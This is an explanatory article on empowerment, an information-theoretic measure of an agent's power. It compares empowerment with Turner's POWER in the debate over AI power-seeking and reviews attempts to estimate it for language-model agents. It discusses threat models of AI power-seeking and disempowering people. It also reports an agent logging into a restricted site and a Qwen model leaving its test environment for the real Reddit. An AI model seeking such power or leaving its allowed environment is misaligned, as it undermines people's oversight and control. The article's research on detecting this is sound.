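# Empowerment: channel capacity as a measure of AI power

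## What is empowerment, and how is it calculated?

Empowerment is a measure, in bits, of how much an agent's actions could affect what the agent later senses. An agent here is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire introduced empowerment in 2005 to study animals and robots. Writers on AI safety have since used it as a candidate definition of power.

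The definition of power matters because a well-known argument about AI depends on it. The argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so a capable AI system will tend to seek it whatever else it wants, possibly at humanity's expense. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of this claim but finds no satisfactory general formalisation of it in the earlier literature. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the claim, arguing that even if power would be useful to an agent, this does not show that the agent would pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Tarsney quotes an objection from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow that if "power" just means the ability to pursue one's ends without cost, then power is useful by definition and the claim is uninteresting. Empowerment avoids this objection because its definition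 does not mention goals.

A measure of power is also needed in practice. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) points out that without one, nobody can recognise an AI that is amassing power or track how much power people retain. The best-known rival measure is POWER, from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which averages how well an optimal agent could do across many possible goals.

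### The definition

Researchers usually model an agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. Most work with MDPs adds a reward function, which scores the states the agent visits, but empowerment can be calculated without one.

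Calculating empowerment requires two ideas from information theory. The first, mutual information, is the average number of bits you gain about one variable by learning another. A friend's truthful report of a fair coin toss gives you one bit about the coin, while a random answer gives you none. In symbols, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, in bits, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known.

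A channel is anything that turns inputs into outputs with fixed probabilities, such as a telephone line. The mutual information between its input and output depends partly on how often the sender uses each input. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can achieve, so it depends only on the channel.

The 2005 proposal treats the agent as the sender and its own future sensor as the receiver. In Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, the input is a sequence of n actions, Aⁿ, and the output is the sensor reading n steps later, Sₜ₊ₙ. The n-step empowerment of a state is the capacity of that channel:

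E = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ), with the maximum over all probability distributions on n-step action sequences.

The horizon n is the number of steps ahead at which the effects of actions count. Empowerment is zero when the agent's choice of actions doesn't affect what it will sense. It rises with the number of futures the agent could bring about and tell apart.

This version is "open-loop", meaning the agent fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance and observes nothing until the end. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a newer closed-loop version, in which each action may depend on what has happened so far and the output is the whole path of states. The closed-loop value is never lower than the open-loop one, because a closed-loop agent can still fix its sequence in advance.

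### Why a measure without a task

Klyubin and colleagues took biology as their model in looking for a utility function (a score for how much an agent should prefer each situation) that nobody would have to redesign for each new task. In *Empowerment*, a companion paper from the same year, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv argue that natural selection gives animals hardly enough feedback to learn from, since much of it comes in the form of death. A more immediate signal might help them survive, such as sugar concentration for a bacterium, social rank for a chimpanzee or money for a person, but each of these is specific to its case.

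On this view, they all provide options. Othello players made a strategic breakthrough when they began to value mobility, the number of moves available. In general, though, counting moves is too crude, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have several possible results. Channel capacity accounts for both complications and applies to any body with sensors and actuators. The 2005 papers summarize the advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

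The idea that animals behave this way is a hypothesis. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a survey of the first years of work, states that the research up to then had not settled it. The measure can be used even if the hypothesis is false.

### Counting reachable states

In a deterministic world, each action sequence has exactly one result, so calculating empowerment reduces to counting. Knowing the sequence leaves no uncertainty about the reading, so H(S|A) is zero and only H(S) remains. H(S) is largest when every reachable reading is equally likely, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct reachable readings.

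An agent that senses its position on an open square grid might have five moves: a step in any of four directions, or staying put. In one step it can reach 5 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. Two steps allow 25 sequences, but many end in the same cell (left then right ends where staying twice does), so the agent can reach only 13 cells, or 3.70 bits. In general, it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps. In a corner, where walking into a wall leaves the agent in place, it can reach 3 cells in one step (1.58 bits) and 6 in two (2.58 bits), fewer than half the 13 it can reach in two steps on the open grid.

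Klyubin and colleagues used the open grid for one of their first experiments. They set the horizon at five steps. On an empty grid, the agent can reach 61 cells from any starting cell, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. They then placed a single box on the grid and recalculated empowerment for each starting cell under four conditions.

| | Box is fixed | Agent can push the box |
|---|---|---|
| Agent senses the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |
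| Agent does not sense the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |

A fixed box blocks some paths, so empowerment is slightly lower beside it. A box that the agent can push and sense raises empowerment nearby, because different routes to the same cell can leave the box in different places. Near the box, the agent can bring about roughly 220 distinguishable combinations of its own position and the box's. If the agent can still push the box but can't sense it, the gain disappears entirely. All four cases use the same formula, which has no term for boxes.

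They also mapped a maze of ten cells by ten. Ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits and tended to be highest in cells with a short average distance to the rest of the maze. So empowerment calculated over only ten steps reflected something about the layout of the whole maze. Salge and colleagues caution that no one knows how far this generalises. It fails whenever something important lies just past the horizon. In the pushable-box example, an agent six steps from the box gets no signal that the box exists.

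### Noise, and why the maximum matters

Suppose an agent has two actions, each meant to produce its own outcome. Without noise, its empowerment is one bit. If each action instead succeeds 90% of the time and produces the other action's outcome the rest of the time, someone who sees the outcome is left with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which action the agent took, so empowerment falls to 0.53 bits. If actions still fail 10% of the time but a failure produces a third, recognisable outcome, such as nothing happening, empowerment is 0.9 bits, because the sensor shows which attempts failed and every other outcome identifies the action.

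The definition takes a maximum over input probabilities because giving every action equal weight can understate the agent's choice of outcomes. Equal weights are best in the two-action case, but Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. With equal weights, the outcome is nearly always the first state, and the mutual information is only about 0.05 nats. (A nat is the unit that natural logarithms give, about 1.44 bits.) The capacity is 0.69 nats, exactly one bit, because the maximisation puts half of the probability on the hundredth action. Capacity therefore reflects the two states the agent can choose between, regardless of how many actions lead to each.

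The error grows with the horizon. In another of their examples, an agent has two actions with distinct outcomes, but most longer sequences end in a trap it cannot leave. Expressed as an effective number of choices rather than a logarithm, capacity stays at 2 from one step to five, while the equal-weight figure falls from 2 to 1.14 because most of the 32 five-step sequences end in the trap.

The maximising distribution is "a device for scoring the state", as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues put it, and not a prediction of how the agent will act. An agent that always presses the first of its 100 buttons has the same empowerment as one that presses the hundredth half the time. Even an agent built to seek empowerment would not choose its actions by sampling from the distribution. In the usual scheme, as Salge and colleagues describe it, such an agent calculates the empowerment of each state it could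 move to next and heads for the one with the most.

### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

When there is noise, counting no longer works, and the standard way to find the maximum is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. It starts from the probabilities of each outcome given each action sequence, and proceeds as follows.

1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
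2. Work out how likely each outcome is under this mixture of sequences.
3. Score each sequence by how far its outcomes stand out from the mixture. For each outcome, take the logarithm of its probability under that sequence divided by its probability under the mixture, then average over the outcomes the sequence produces.
4. Multiply each sequence's probability by e raised to its score, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one.
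5. Repeat from step 2. The average score, weighted by the current probabilities, is the estimate of empowerment; stop when it barely changes.

In the 100-action case, each of the 99 equivalent actions scores ln(1/0.99), or 0.01, and the one distinct action scores ln 100, or 4.61. Step 4 therefore multiplies the probability of the distinct action by 100 and leaves the others almost unchanged. After rescaling, the distinct action has probability one half and the other 99 share the remaining half. Every action now scores ln 2, so further rounds change nothing, and the answer is 0.69 nats after a single round. Noisy problems take longer, but *Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel* (2026) states that the result is guaranteed to converge to the capacity as the number of rounds increases.

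Empowerment is hard to calculate over long horizons because the number of action sequences grows exponentially. With five moves there are 5 sequences at a horizon of one step, 3,125 at five steps and nearly 9.8 million at ten. In Jung and colleagues' version for continuous states, the work in each round grows with the square of the number of sequences, so every extra step multiplies it by 25. They mostly looked three or five steps ahead. The modeller also can't reuse the answer for one state to calculate the next. Standard methods for finding good policies pass values between neighbouring states, but each state's empowerment is a separate optimisation problem, as *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) observes.

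Salge and colleagues describe one way to reduce the computation, called "impoverished empowerment", which keeps only the few action sequences that contribute most and then extends those. The full algorithm still works on small puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi task in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025), but larger systems need approximate estimators.

### What the modeller must choose

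To calculate a state's empowerment, someone must first choose the sensor, the horizon and the resolution. The box experiment has already shown the effect of the sensor. Klyubin and colleagues give an everyday example: turning a page with the left or right hand counts as one action if the sensor registers only the page, but as two if it also registers the hands. They also used an evolutionary algorithm to design the sensor of an agent on a grid with a signal source, selecting for four-step empowerment. The most empowering sensor depended on the agent's location. Near the source, the winning sensors registered the agent's displacement from it, while farther away they registered little more than its direction.

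The horizon can be too short or too long. With a horizon of one step, an agent in the middle of a locked room three cells wide scores the same as an agent in an open field. With 100 steps, an agent in the ten-by-ten maze can get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and the measure can't distinguish good positions from bad. A sensor that remembers every past action also makes all states score the same, because every action sequence becomes distinguishable. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an all-knowing, all-powerful agent finds no state better than another. Their survey described how much sensing and acting ability to grant the agent as an open research question.

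When positions and forces vary continuously, the choice of resolution causes the most trouble. One simple approach is to sort the values into bins, but this can create false differences in empowerment. For example, suppose an agent on a line can move 0.2 to the left or right, and its position is rounded to the nearest whole number. From 1.5 it can reach two bins, so its empowerment is one bit. From 1.0 both moves end in the same bin, so its empowerment is zero bits, even though the line is the same everywhere.

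Using finer bins does not make the estimate converge on a finite value either, because without noise the true value is infinite. A real number has infinitely many digits, so if an agent can choose its action and sense the effect with perfect precision, a single action can carry an unlimited message. In a computer simulation, the agent has a finite list of action sequences, which limits the score. But nearly every sequence ends somewhere at least minutely different, so almost every starting state gets the maximum score.

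Adding noise keeps the capacity finite by blurring neighbouring outcomes together. Jung and colleagues add a little Gaussian noise to deterministic systems and interpret it as the limited precision of real hardware. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, include both sensor noise and a cap on action strength in the calculation. For the simplest such channel, the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + P/N), where P is the power of the actions as they reach the sensor and N is the power of the noise. A P/N ratio of 15 gives a capacity of 2 bits, and a ratio of 255 gives 4 bits. As N shrinks towards zero, the capacity grows without limit.

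In a continuous system, the number of bits of empowerment depends on the noise level the modeller picked, so values from models with different noise are not comparable. The ranking of states within one model may be more reliable. *C-STEP* (2026) argues that equal noise in every state shifts all the values by the same constant, so the most empowered state stays the same. That reasoning works when the noise is small compared with the effects of the actions. Otherwise the ranking can change, as a pendulum example in Salge and colleagues' survey shows. With a weak motor, an agent that seeks empowerment swings the pendulum up and balances it at the top. At some stronger settings, a second peak of empowerment appears around the lowest point, and the same agent leaves the pendulum hanging.

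## Is empowerment a better definition of power than Turner's POWER?

Turner and colleagues considered empowerment when they wrote their theorems on power-seeking, but decided against it. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) writes that POWER "seems better" than empowerment. This judgement is convincing for the original version of empowerment, which depends only on where an agent ends up, but less so for versions that count whole paths. POWER also requires someone to decide which goals to average over, a weakness that empowerment avoids.

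### How POWER works

One prominent view in philosophy is that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner and colleagues turn this into a formula by treating each possible goal as a reward function. An agent's ability to achieve one goal is its optimal value, the most reward that any policy could collect from the agent's current state. POWER averages this over many goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)], where E is the average over reward functions R drawn from a chosen distribution.

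Here s is the current state, V* is the optimal value for R, and γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can't change which state it is already in. The factor in front converts the total discounted reward into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

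Turner and colleagues work through three small cases, in which each state's reward is drawn independently, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. In a dead end, the agent stays in one state forever. In what might be called a free pair, it can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state and remain there. In a bounce pair, it can also stay or move, but the neighbour always sends it straight back. The paper gives no empowerment values for these cases, so the bit values below are calculated separately by counting reachable states.

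| Starting state | Empowerment at any horizon | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 0 bits | 1/2 |
| Bounce pair | 1 bit | 7/12 as γ nears 1 |
| Free pair | 1 bit | 2/3 |

The agent in the dead end gets its state's reward, which averages 1/2. In the free pair it can settle in the better of two states, and the better of two random draws averages 2/3. The agent in the bounce pair can visit a better neighbour only every other step, so its POWER is lower, at (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). Empowerment doesn't distinguish the two pairs, because in both the agent can choose to be in either state after any number of steps.

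### The objections to counting endpoints

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues make three objections to empowerment. One is that its horizon is arbitrary and ignores how much the agent discounts the future. This only partly favours POWER, which also changes with the discount factor γ. The bounce pair's POWER falls from 2/3 when γ is near 0 to 7/12 when γ is near 1. But POWER changes smoothly with γ, and γ can describe the agent's own patience, whereas the modeller picks the horizon.

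Another objection is that empowerment may not converge as the horizon grows. Suppose an agent at a hub can step to either of two spokes, each of which sends it straight back. After an odd number of steps it can be at either spoke, so its empowerment is one bit. After an even number it must be at the hub, so its empowerment is zero. POWER does converge, in this case to 7/12.

The most serious objection is that empowerment doesn't fully measure an agent's control over the path it takes. Suppose an agent passes through one of two intermediate states and then reaches one of two final states. In one environment, each intermediate state leads to a different final state, so the agent's first choice determines both. In another, the agent can reach either final state from either intermediate state. Empowerment is one bit in both environments, whether the horizon is one step or two. But an agent with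 one preference about the intermediate state and another about the final state can always satisfy both only in the second environment.

Turner and colleagues concede that a different version of empowerment might handle these cases. They suggest measuring the capacity from actions to trajectories, the full sequences of states the agent passes through. In the example above, the two environments allow two and four trajectories, so they now score 1 and 2 bits. Over three steps, an agent that can choose freely at each step has 8 possible trajectories in the free pair and 5 in the bounce pair, or 3 bits and 2.32 bits. This matches POWER's ordering. The totals grow with the horizon, but the number of bits per step converges to 1 for the free pair and about 0.69 for the bounce pair.

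Their suggestion is narrower than this, since it covers only trajectories that come from stationary policies, under which an agent always does the same thing in the same state. That leaves three trajectories in the free pair (1.58 bits) and two in the bounce pair (1 bit), so the free pair still ranks higher. But the restriction changes how the hub compares with the bounce pair. Each has two stationary trajectories, and with evenly spread rewards they have identical POWER at every discount rate. If the agent can choose freely at each step, the hub has 4 three-step trajectories and the bounce pair has 5.

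The extra trajectories mix staying and moving, such as staying for a step, visiting the neighbour and returning. No reward function of the kind POWER uses makes such a path the single best one, because each state's reward is the same on every visit. An agent might still care about the order of events, for example when spelling out a message. Tarsney makes the related point that the power-seeking theorems assume an agent's goal is a discounted sum of separate rewards over time. Counting free trajectories includes control over the order of events, which this assumption leaves out unless the modeller builds the history into the state.

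Trajectory-based empowerment is now an established alternative. The closed-loop version that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use takes the whole path as its output. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) gives a more general definition, in which the modeller chooses one window of time for the actions and another for the observations. This definition replaces mutual information with directed information, which counts only influence that runs forward from actions to observations. The change matters when an agent reacts to what it sees, because its observations then affect its actions too. Klyubin and colleagues' open-loop measure is a special case of this general definition. The objection about paths therefore applies to the 2005 definition, and the trajectory-based versions address it.

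### Which goals to average over

POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions. If the distribution puts all its weight on a goal that rewards only the dead end, then the dead end has the maximum POWER of 1 and the free pair has none. Turner and colleagues point this out, and their main theorems are a response to it. For any distribution, across all the ways of shuffling which states get which rewards, the free pair has more POWER than the dead end at least as often as the reverse. In that sense, it has more POWER for "most" distributions.

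Each shuffle counts equally in this result, although designers are more likely to choose some goals than others. Thorstad gives the example of a person who helps an old lady across the street when they could have robbed her. Swapping the values this person places on the two outcomes would make them a robber, but that doesn't mean they could easily have become one.

Thorstad also describes a modified environment in which the shutdown state becomes "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland had 99 states and the agent could move freely between them, POWER there would be 0.99 with each state's reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, compared with 1/2 for ordinary shutdown. Empowerment would also be misleadingly high, at 6.63 bits, if the agent's sensor registered every state separately. To get a sensible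 answer, the modeller must treat the states as alike, by giving them all the same reward when measuring POWER or by using a sensor that doesn't tell them apart when measuring empowerment.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues for a measure of power that needs no distribution of goals. The paper concerns a person who comes to rely on an AI adviser. Since that person has one set of values, Oberman sees no reason to average over others. The measure should also reflect steering rather than luck, be zero when the AI's messages have no effect, and allow a drop in power to count as a loss to the person.

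By these standards, POWER fails on both goals and luck. The agent in the dead end has no choices but still has a POWER of 1/2, and it would have more if the distribution favoured its state. Its empowerment is zero in either case. Empowerment needs no distribution of goals and isn't affected by luck. Oberman still rejects it as a measure of loss, because a lost bit might concern something the person doesn't care about, and keeps it only as a sanity check.

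Leaving goals out also limits what a measure can predict. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can always predict which of two situations an agent is more likely to choose, unless we know something about the distribution of its goals. The proof compares two kinds of control over a lottery. With a veto, the agent rules out one outcome, and the rest are equally likely. With a boost, it makes one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

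Suppose there are ten outcomes. An agent that dislikes only one of them prefers the veto, which guarantees an acceptable result, to the boost, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance of the bad one. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the boost, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance of success instead of 1 in 9. Empowerment ranks the veto higher (0.152 bits, against 0.133 for the boost), while POWER with evenly spread rewards ranks the boost higher (0.568, against 0.545 for the veto). A different reward distribution could reverse the POWER ranking. The empowerment ranking would stay the same, but it would be wrong for any agent that wants only one outcome.

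Oberman notes that when one situation offers every future that another does and more, any measure that rises with the set of available futures must rank it higher. POWER and empowerment can therefore rank two situations differently only when each offers something the other lacks. Tarsney adds that an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power is close to the first case, since almost any goal would favour taking that power.

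### What the agent knows how to do

POWER assumes that the agent plays optimally. Turner and colleagues use a lottery to show why this is a problem. One of your possible policies is to pick the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win.

Their formal example gives an agent 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ actions. Going left leads to a state where half of the actions reach one final state and half reach another. Going right leads to a state where one specific action reaches one final state, another specific action reaches a second, and all the other actions reach a third. With evenly spread rewards, POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. But an agent that must learn by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two special actions, so its POWER on the right is effectively 1/2.

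To handle this, they define a suboptimal version of POWER that replaces the best policy for each goal with the best one the agent knows. At the start of the example, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2. One that knows everything except the two special actions can choose among three final states and scores 3/4. One with full knowledge can choose among five and scores 5/6.

Empowerment has the same flaw. It is 1 bit on the left and 1.58 bits on the right, whether or not the agent could ever find the special actions. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) makes the same point when it says that channel capacity corresponds to fully rational actors. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) calls the capacity potential empowerment and distinguishes it from effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between actions and later states under the policy an agent actually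 follows.

Effective empowerment accounts for the agent's ignorance, but it treats options the agent never uses as options it doesn't have. Someone who knows how to reach every room in a building but always goes to the same one has zero effective empowerment, because their actions never vary. Suboptimal POWER doesn't have this problem, since it depends on what the agent would do under each goal. It is the better definition for an agent with limited knowledge, but calculating it requires knowing how the agent would behave if its goal changed.

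The assumption of optimal play also limits what we can conclude from the theorems about real systems. In May 2023 Turner added a note to an earlier post that explained the theorems. Turner stood by the post's narrow technical claims but called it practically irrelevant to alignment, arguing that reward functions are not goals and that real-world policies are not optimal. This is a criticism of using the theorems to predict how trained systems will behave, so POWER could still be a reasonable definition of what an agent is able to do.

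### Power over other people

Concern about AI is mostly about power over people, which neither empowerment nor POWER defines. Thorstad observes that an agent can seek power in Turner and colleagues' sense in order to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. Showing that agents will become better able to achieve their goals does not show that they will disempower anyone. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power away from others.

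Tarsney gives an example in which power isn't competitive at all. A group of friends is ordering a pizza, and each would accept anyone else's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the order. If there are three friends and eight possible pizzas, each friend has 3 bits of empowerment. Suppose one friend stops giving way while the other two remain deferential. The other two drop to zero, because their suggestions no longer make any difference. The stubborn friend still has 3 bits, despite now controlling what everyone eats. The stubborn friend's POWER doesn't change either. If you measured only the agent you were worried about, you would miss the change, because it shows up only in the scores of the people around it.

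Even measuring everyone has a limitation, because both formulas take other agents' behaviour as a given part of the environment. Oberman instead defines a person's power as what they can guarantee whatever the AI does. In the paper's smallest example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task they value at 1 and an easy one they value at 0. They follow the AI's advice 60% of the time, say, and otherwise do as they intended. If the AI always recommends the hard task, the person gets the full value every round. But they can guarantee only 0.4, because the AI could start recommending the easy task. Under Oberman's definition, the person has therefore lost power even while the AI is helping them.

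### Power for its own sake

Turner and colleagues treat power as a means to reward. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that highly capable agents would also seek power for its own sake. They study Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that learns by predicting its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal reward-maximiser, which considers every computable environment and needs unlimited computation.

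The argument uses variational empowerment, an approximation that relies on a learned guess about which actions led to a given outcome. Hayashi and Takahashi write it as the true empowerment minus a penalty that measures how far the agent's current policy is from the optimal one. They argue that the penalty shrinks to zero as the agent learns, so the agent ends up maximising empowerment.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the true empowerment need not rise when the penalty disappears and the approximation becomes accurate. An agent whose best policy leads into a dead end could learn that policy perfectly and have zero empowerment once there. The argument that the penalty disappears also has a gap. Earlier work on Self-AIXI showed that its expected reward approaches the optimum if the true environment is among its hypotheses, but two policies can earn the same reward and still differ,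 since several actions may be equally good.

Hayashi and Takahashi describe their results as "primarily conceptual" and report no experiments. Their example of intrinsic power-seeking is an agent that, given two regions with the same short-term reward, prefers the one where it has more control. That preference follows if the agent's objective already includes empowerment. They say that Self-AIXI converges on the behaviour of AIXI, which maximises reward alone and would give up all its options if that produced the most reward.

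## Can empowerment be measured in AI systems?

Researchers have estimated a form of empowerment for AI agents that browse websites and call software tools. They measure a different quantity from the channel capacity in the 2005 definition, which affects what a high or low score means.

A language-model agent acts by writing text, such as a command to a web browser, and reads the result as more text. Calculating its channel capacity exactly with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm would require a list of every possible action and the probability of each outcome for each action. If a command consists of ten tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰ possible commands for a single step. Nobody knows the outcome probabilities either, since they depend on how websites, databases and people respond.

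### Guessing the action from the outcome

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoid listing every possibility by training a neural network to guess which actions led to an outcome. Mutual information is symmetric, so actions carry as much information about outcomes as outcomes do about actions. If the network can tell from the final state what the agent did, the agent's actions made a difference. The result is a lower bound on the true value:

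I(A; S′) ≥ H(A) + E[log q(A | s, S′)]

Here, s is the starting state, A is the action sequence, and S′ is the final state. E is an average over recorded attempts, and q is the probability the network gives to the sequence the agent took. The two sides are equal when the network's probabilities are correct. Nobody needs to know the outcome probabilities, because the agent can try actions and record what happens.

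The earlier agent, whose two actions each produce the other's outcome 10% of the time, has an empowerment of 0.53 bits. A network that assigns 90% probability to the matching action estimates this correctly. A network that assigns only 60% gives an estimate of 0.20 bits, and an overconfident one that assigns 99% gives 0.32. A low estimate can therefore result from a poor network rather than low empowerment.

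Mohamed and Rezende alternate between improving the guesses and adjusting the action probabilities, so their method still aims to estimate capacity. In environments small enough for exact calculation, it produced the same behaviour as the exact values, and they then applied it to agents that see only raw pixels. But adjusting the action probabilities requires an agent that can try any action the researcher wants to test. With a language-model agent, researchers usually have only a record of the actions the model took.

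### Effective empowerment

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) drops the maximisation for this reason and instead measures effective empowerment, which depends on the agent's actual policy. This measure relates the agent's current action to the state a random number of steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the average is about ten steps.

Suppose an agent faces four doors, each leading to a different room. Its capacity is 2 bits, but if it always takes the same door, its effective empowerment is 0. If it takes its usual door 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, its effective empowerment is 0.24 bits. If it picks doors at random, its effective empowerment is the full 2 bits. So a low score does not show a lack of power. If an AI system could seize control of a network but had never tried, the measure would not count that ability.

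*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves that, over a long enough horizon, average reward is at least a constant times the square root of effective empowerment. The proof assumes that possible rewards are spread uniformly over states, that every state is reachable, and that the agent tends to choose actions with higher expected reward. The first assumption specifies a distribution over goals, which is the kind of assumption empowerment was supposed to avoid. The result is also only a lower bound, so it doesn't rule out high reward when effective empowerment is low.

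### Estimating it from text

Jinyeop Song, Jeff Gore and Max Kleiman-Weiner built EELMA, the first estimator of empowerment for agents that work in text, and describe it in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*.

1. Record many runs of the agent. From each, take an observation, the action that followed, and an observation some random number of steps later.
2. Turn each piece of text into a short list of numbers, using a pretrained language encoder, so that different descriptions of the same situation get similar numbers.
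3. Train a network to pick the true later observation out of a batch that includes observations from other runs. Do this once using only the current observation, and once using the current observation and the action.
4. Subtract the network's score without the action from its score with the action, and average the differences.

The difference approximates the logarithm of how many times more likely the later observation becomes once you know the action. If knowing the action doubles the probability, that case contributes one bit.

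Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on text versions of a five-by-five gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate effective empowerment by counting. The two methods ranked states similarly, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 (1 would be perfect agreement). Their averages matched less closely. In one comparison, EELMA estimated 0.149 bits for the gridworld, where counting gave 0.134, and 0.223 bits for the Tower of Hanoi, where counting gave 0.295. EELMA's estimate can be too high or too low because it is the difference between two approximations. When another language model reworded the observations, the gridworld average barely changed, but the Tower of Hanoi average fell to 0.025 bits.

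They then applied EELMA to WebArena, a set of tasks on imitation websites, with four models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. They compared each model's EELMA score with its average discounted reward, which gives less credit for slower successes. On the GitLab, Reddit and Shopping Admin sites, the rank correlations were between 0.83 and 0.94. On the Shopping site the two measures were unrelated, perhaps because those tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on reaching the right page.

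Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39. Five simpler measures, such as the variety of an agent's actions, did worse, reaching at most 0.16. But with only 16 points, a correlation of 0.39 could plausibly be due to chance. The choice of reward also matters. On Reddit, o3 completed slightly more tasks than GPT-4o (18 of 105, against 15 of 106) but took more steps, and its empowerment was much lower (0.39 bits, against 0.71).

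In the airline tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the empowerment of three Qwen2.5 models rose with their size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, and so did their reward. In the retail tasks, where the models passed only 3–7% of the time, the smaller models had higher empowerment. They invented many kinds of invalid tool call, each of which produced its own error message, and EELMA counted this variety as influence over the environment.

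### Which moments score highest

EELMA can also score single actions. In the two games, valid moves scored higher than invalid ones, such as walking into a box. A more realistic test used a version of the Shopping Admin site where the agent was not logged in automatically and received no reward for logging in. GPT-4o, when it could remember its previous step, found the username and password and logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials scored 0.365 bits on average, while typing invalid ones scored −0.127.

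Song and colleagues suggest using such scores to detect agents that gain access to restricted systems, without having to list every worrying action in advance. The result is promising, but they compared valid logins only with failed ones, so it's unclear how many routine clicks would score just as high. The negative score for invalid entries also indicates error in the estimates, since mutual information can't be below zero. The average error for those entries was at least 0.127 bits, about a third of the score for valid ones. The agent also wasn't doing anything illicit, because its instructions told it where to find the credentials. Song and colleagues note that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is seeking power.

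### Power or competence?

The project began as an attempt to measure the power of language-model agents. Its original plan, *Scaling Empowerment Estimation of a Language Model Agent*, was written for MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, and warned that there was no practical way to do this. The finished paper instead presents empowerment as a proxy for general capability.

Competence better describes what EELMA measures. When Song and colleagues stopped asking the agents to reason step by step before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Capacity stayed the same, because the available moves and their effects hadn't changed, but the agents used their moves less well. The researchers also calculated capacity directly. As they added boxes or disks, effective empowerment fell further below capacity,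 and rewards fell too.

Competence is still relevant to power, because an option that an agent can't find gives it little control. But a single score mixes the agent's skill, opportunities and habits. Qwen2.5, for example, left the imitation site on 40% of its Reddit runs, often for the real Reddit, and this raised its empowerment score even though it was failing its tasks. The score was misleading as a measure of competence but arguably right as a measure of power, since the agent had reached places outside its test environment.

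The agent's goals can also distort the score. In the gridworld, each run has a random destination that is known to the agent but hidden from the estimator. A first step to the left predicts that the agent will end up on the left, partly because the same destination guides its later steps. If an agent always waved at a room before walking to it, the wave would perfectly predict the final room despite having no effect on it, and effective empowerment would count the wave as influence. The 2005 definition avoids this problem because its input is the whole sequence of actions, chosen independently of any hidden goal.

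Even a perfect measurement of empowerment wouldn't show whether an agent controls anything important. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves that an agent can have any number of bits of empowerment over an irrelevant variable while learning nothing about the variable that matters. For example, an agent that can set ten meaningless on/off switches has 10 bits of empowerment. Song and colleagues similarly note that in salary negotiations, one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones. They add that their measure doesn't capture an agent's influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions.

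### Measuring what a bystander loses

Measurement is easier in a simulator, where researchers can restart the same situation and try each action. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated gridworlds to study how an AI that helps one person affects somebody else. Each five-by-five grid contains a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and bystander walk towards their own goals, and boxes can block their way. The assistant can move boxes and learns to help only the user.

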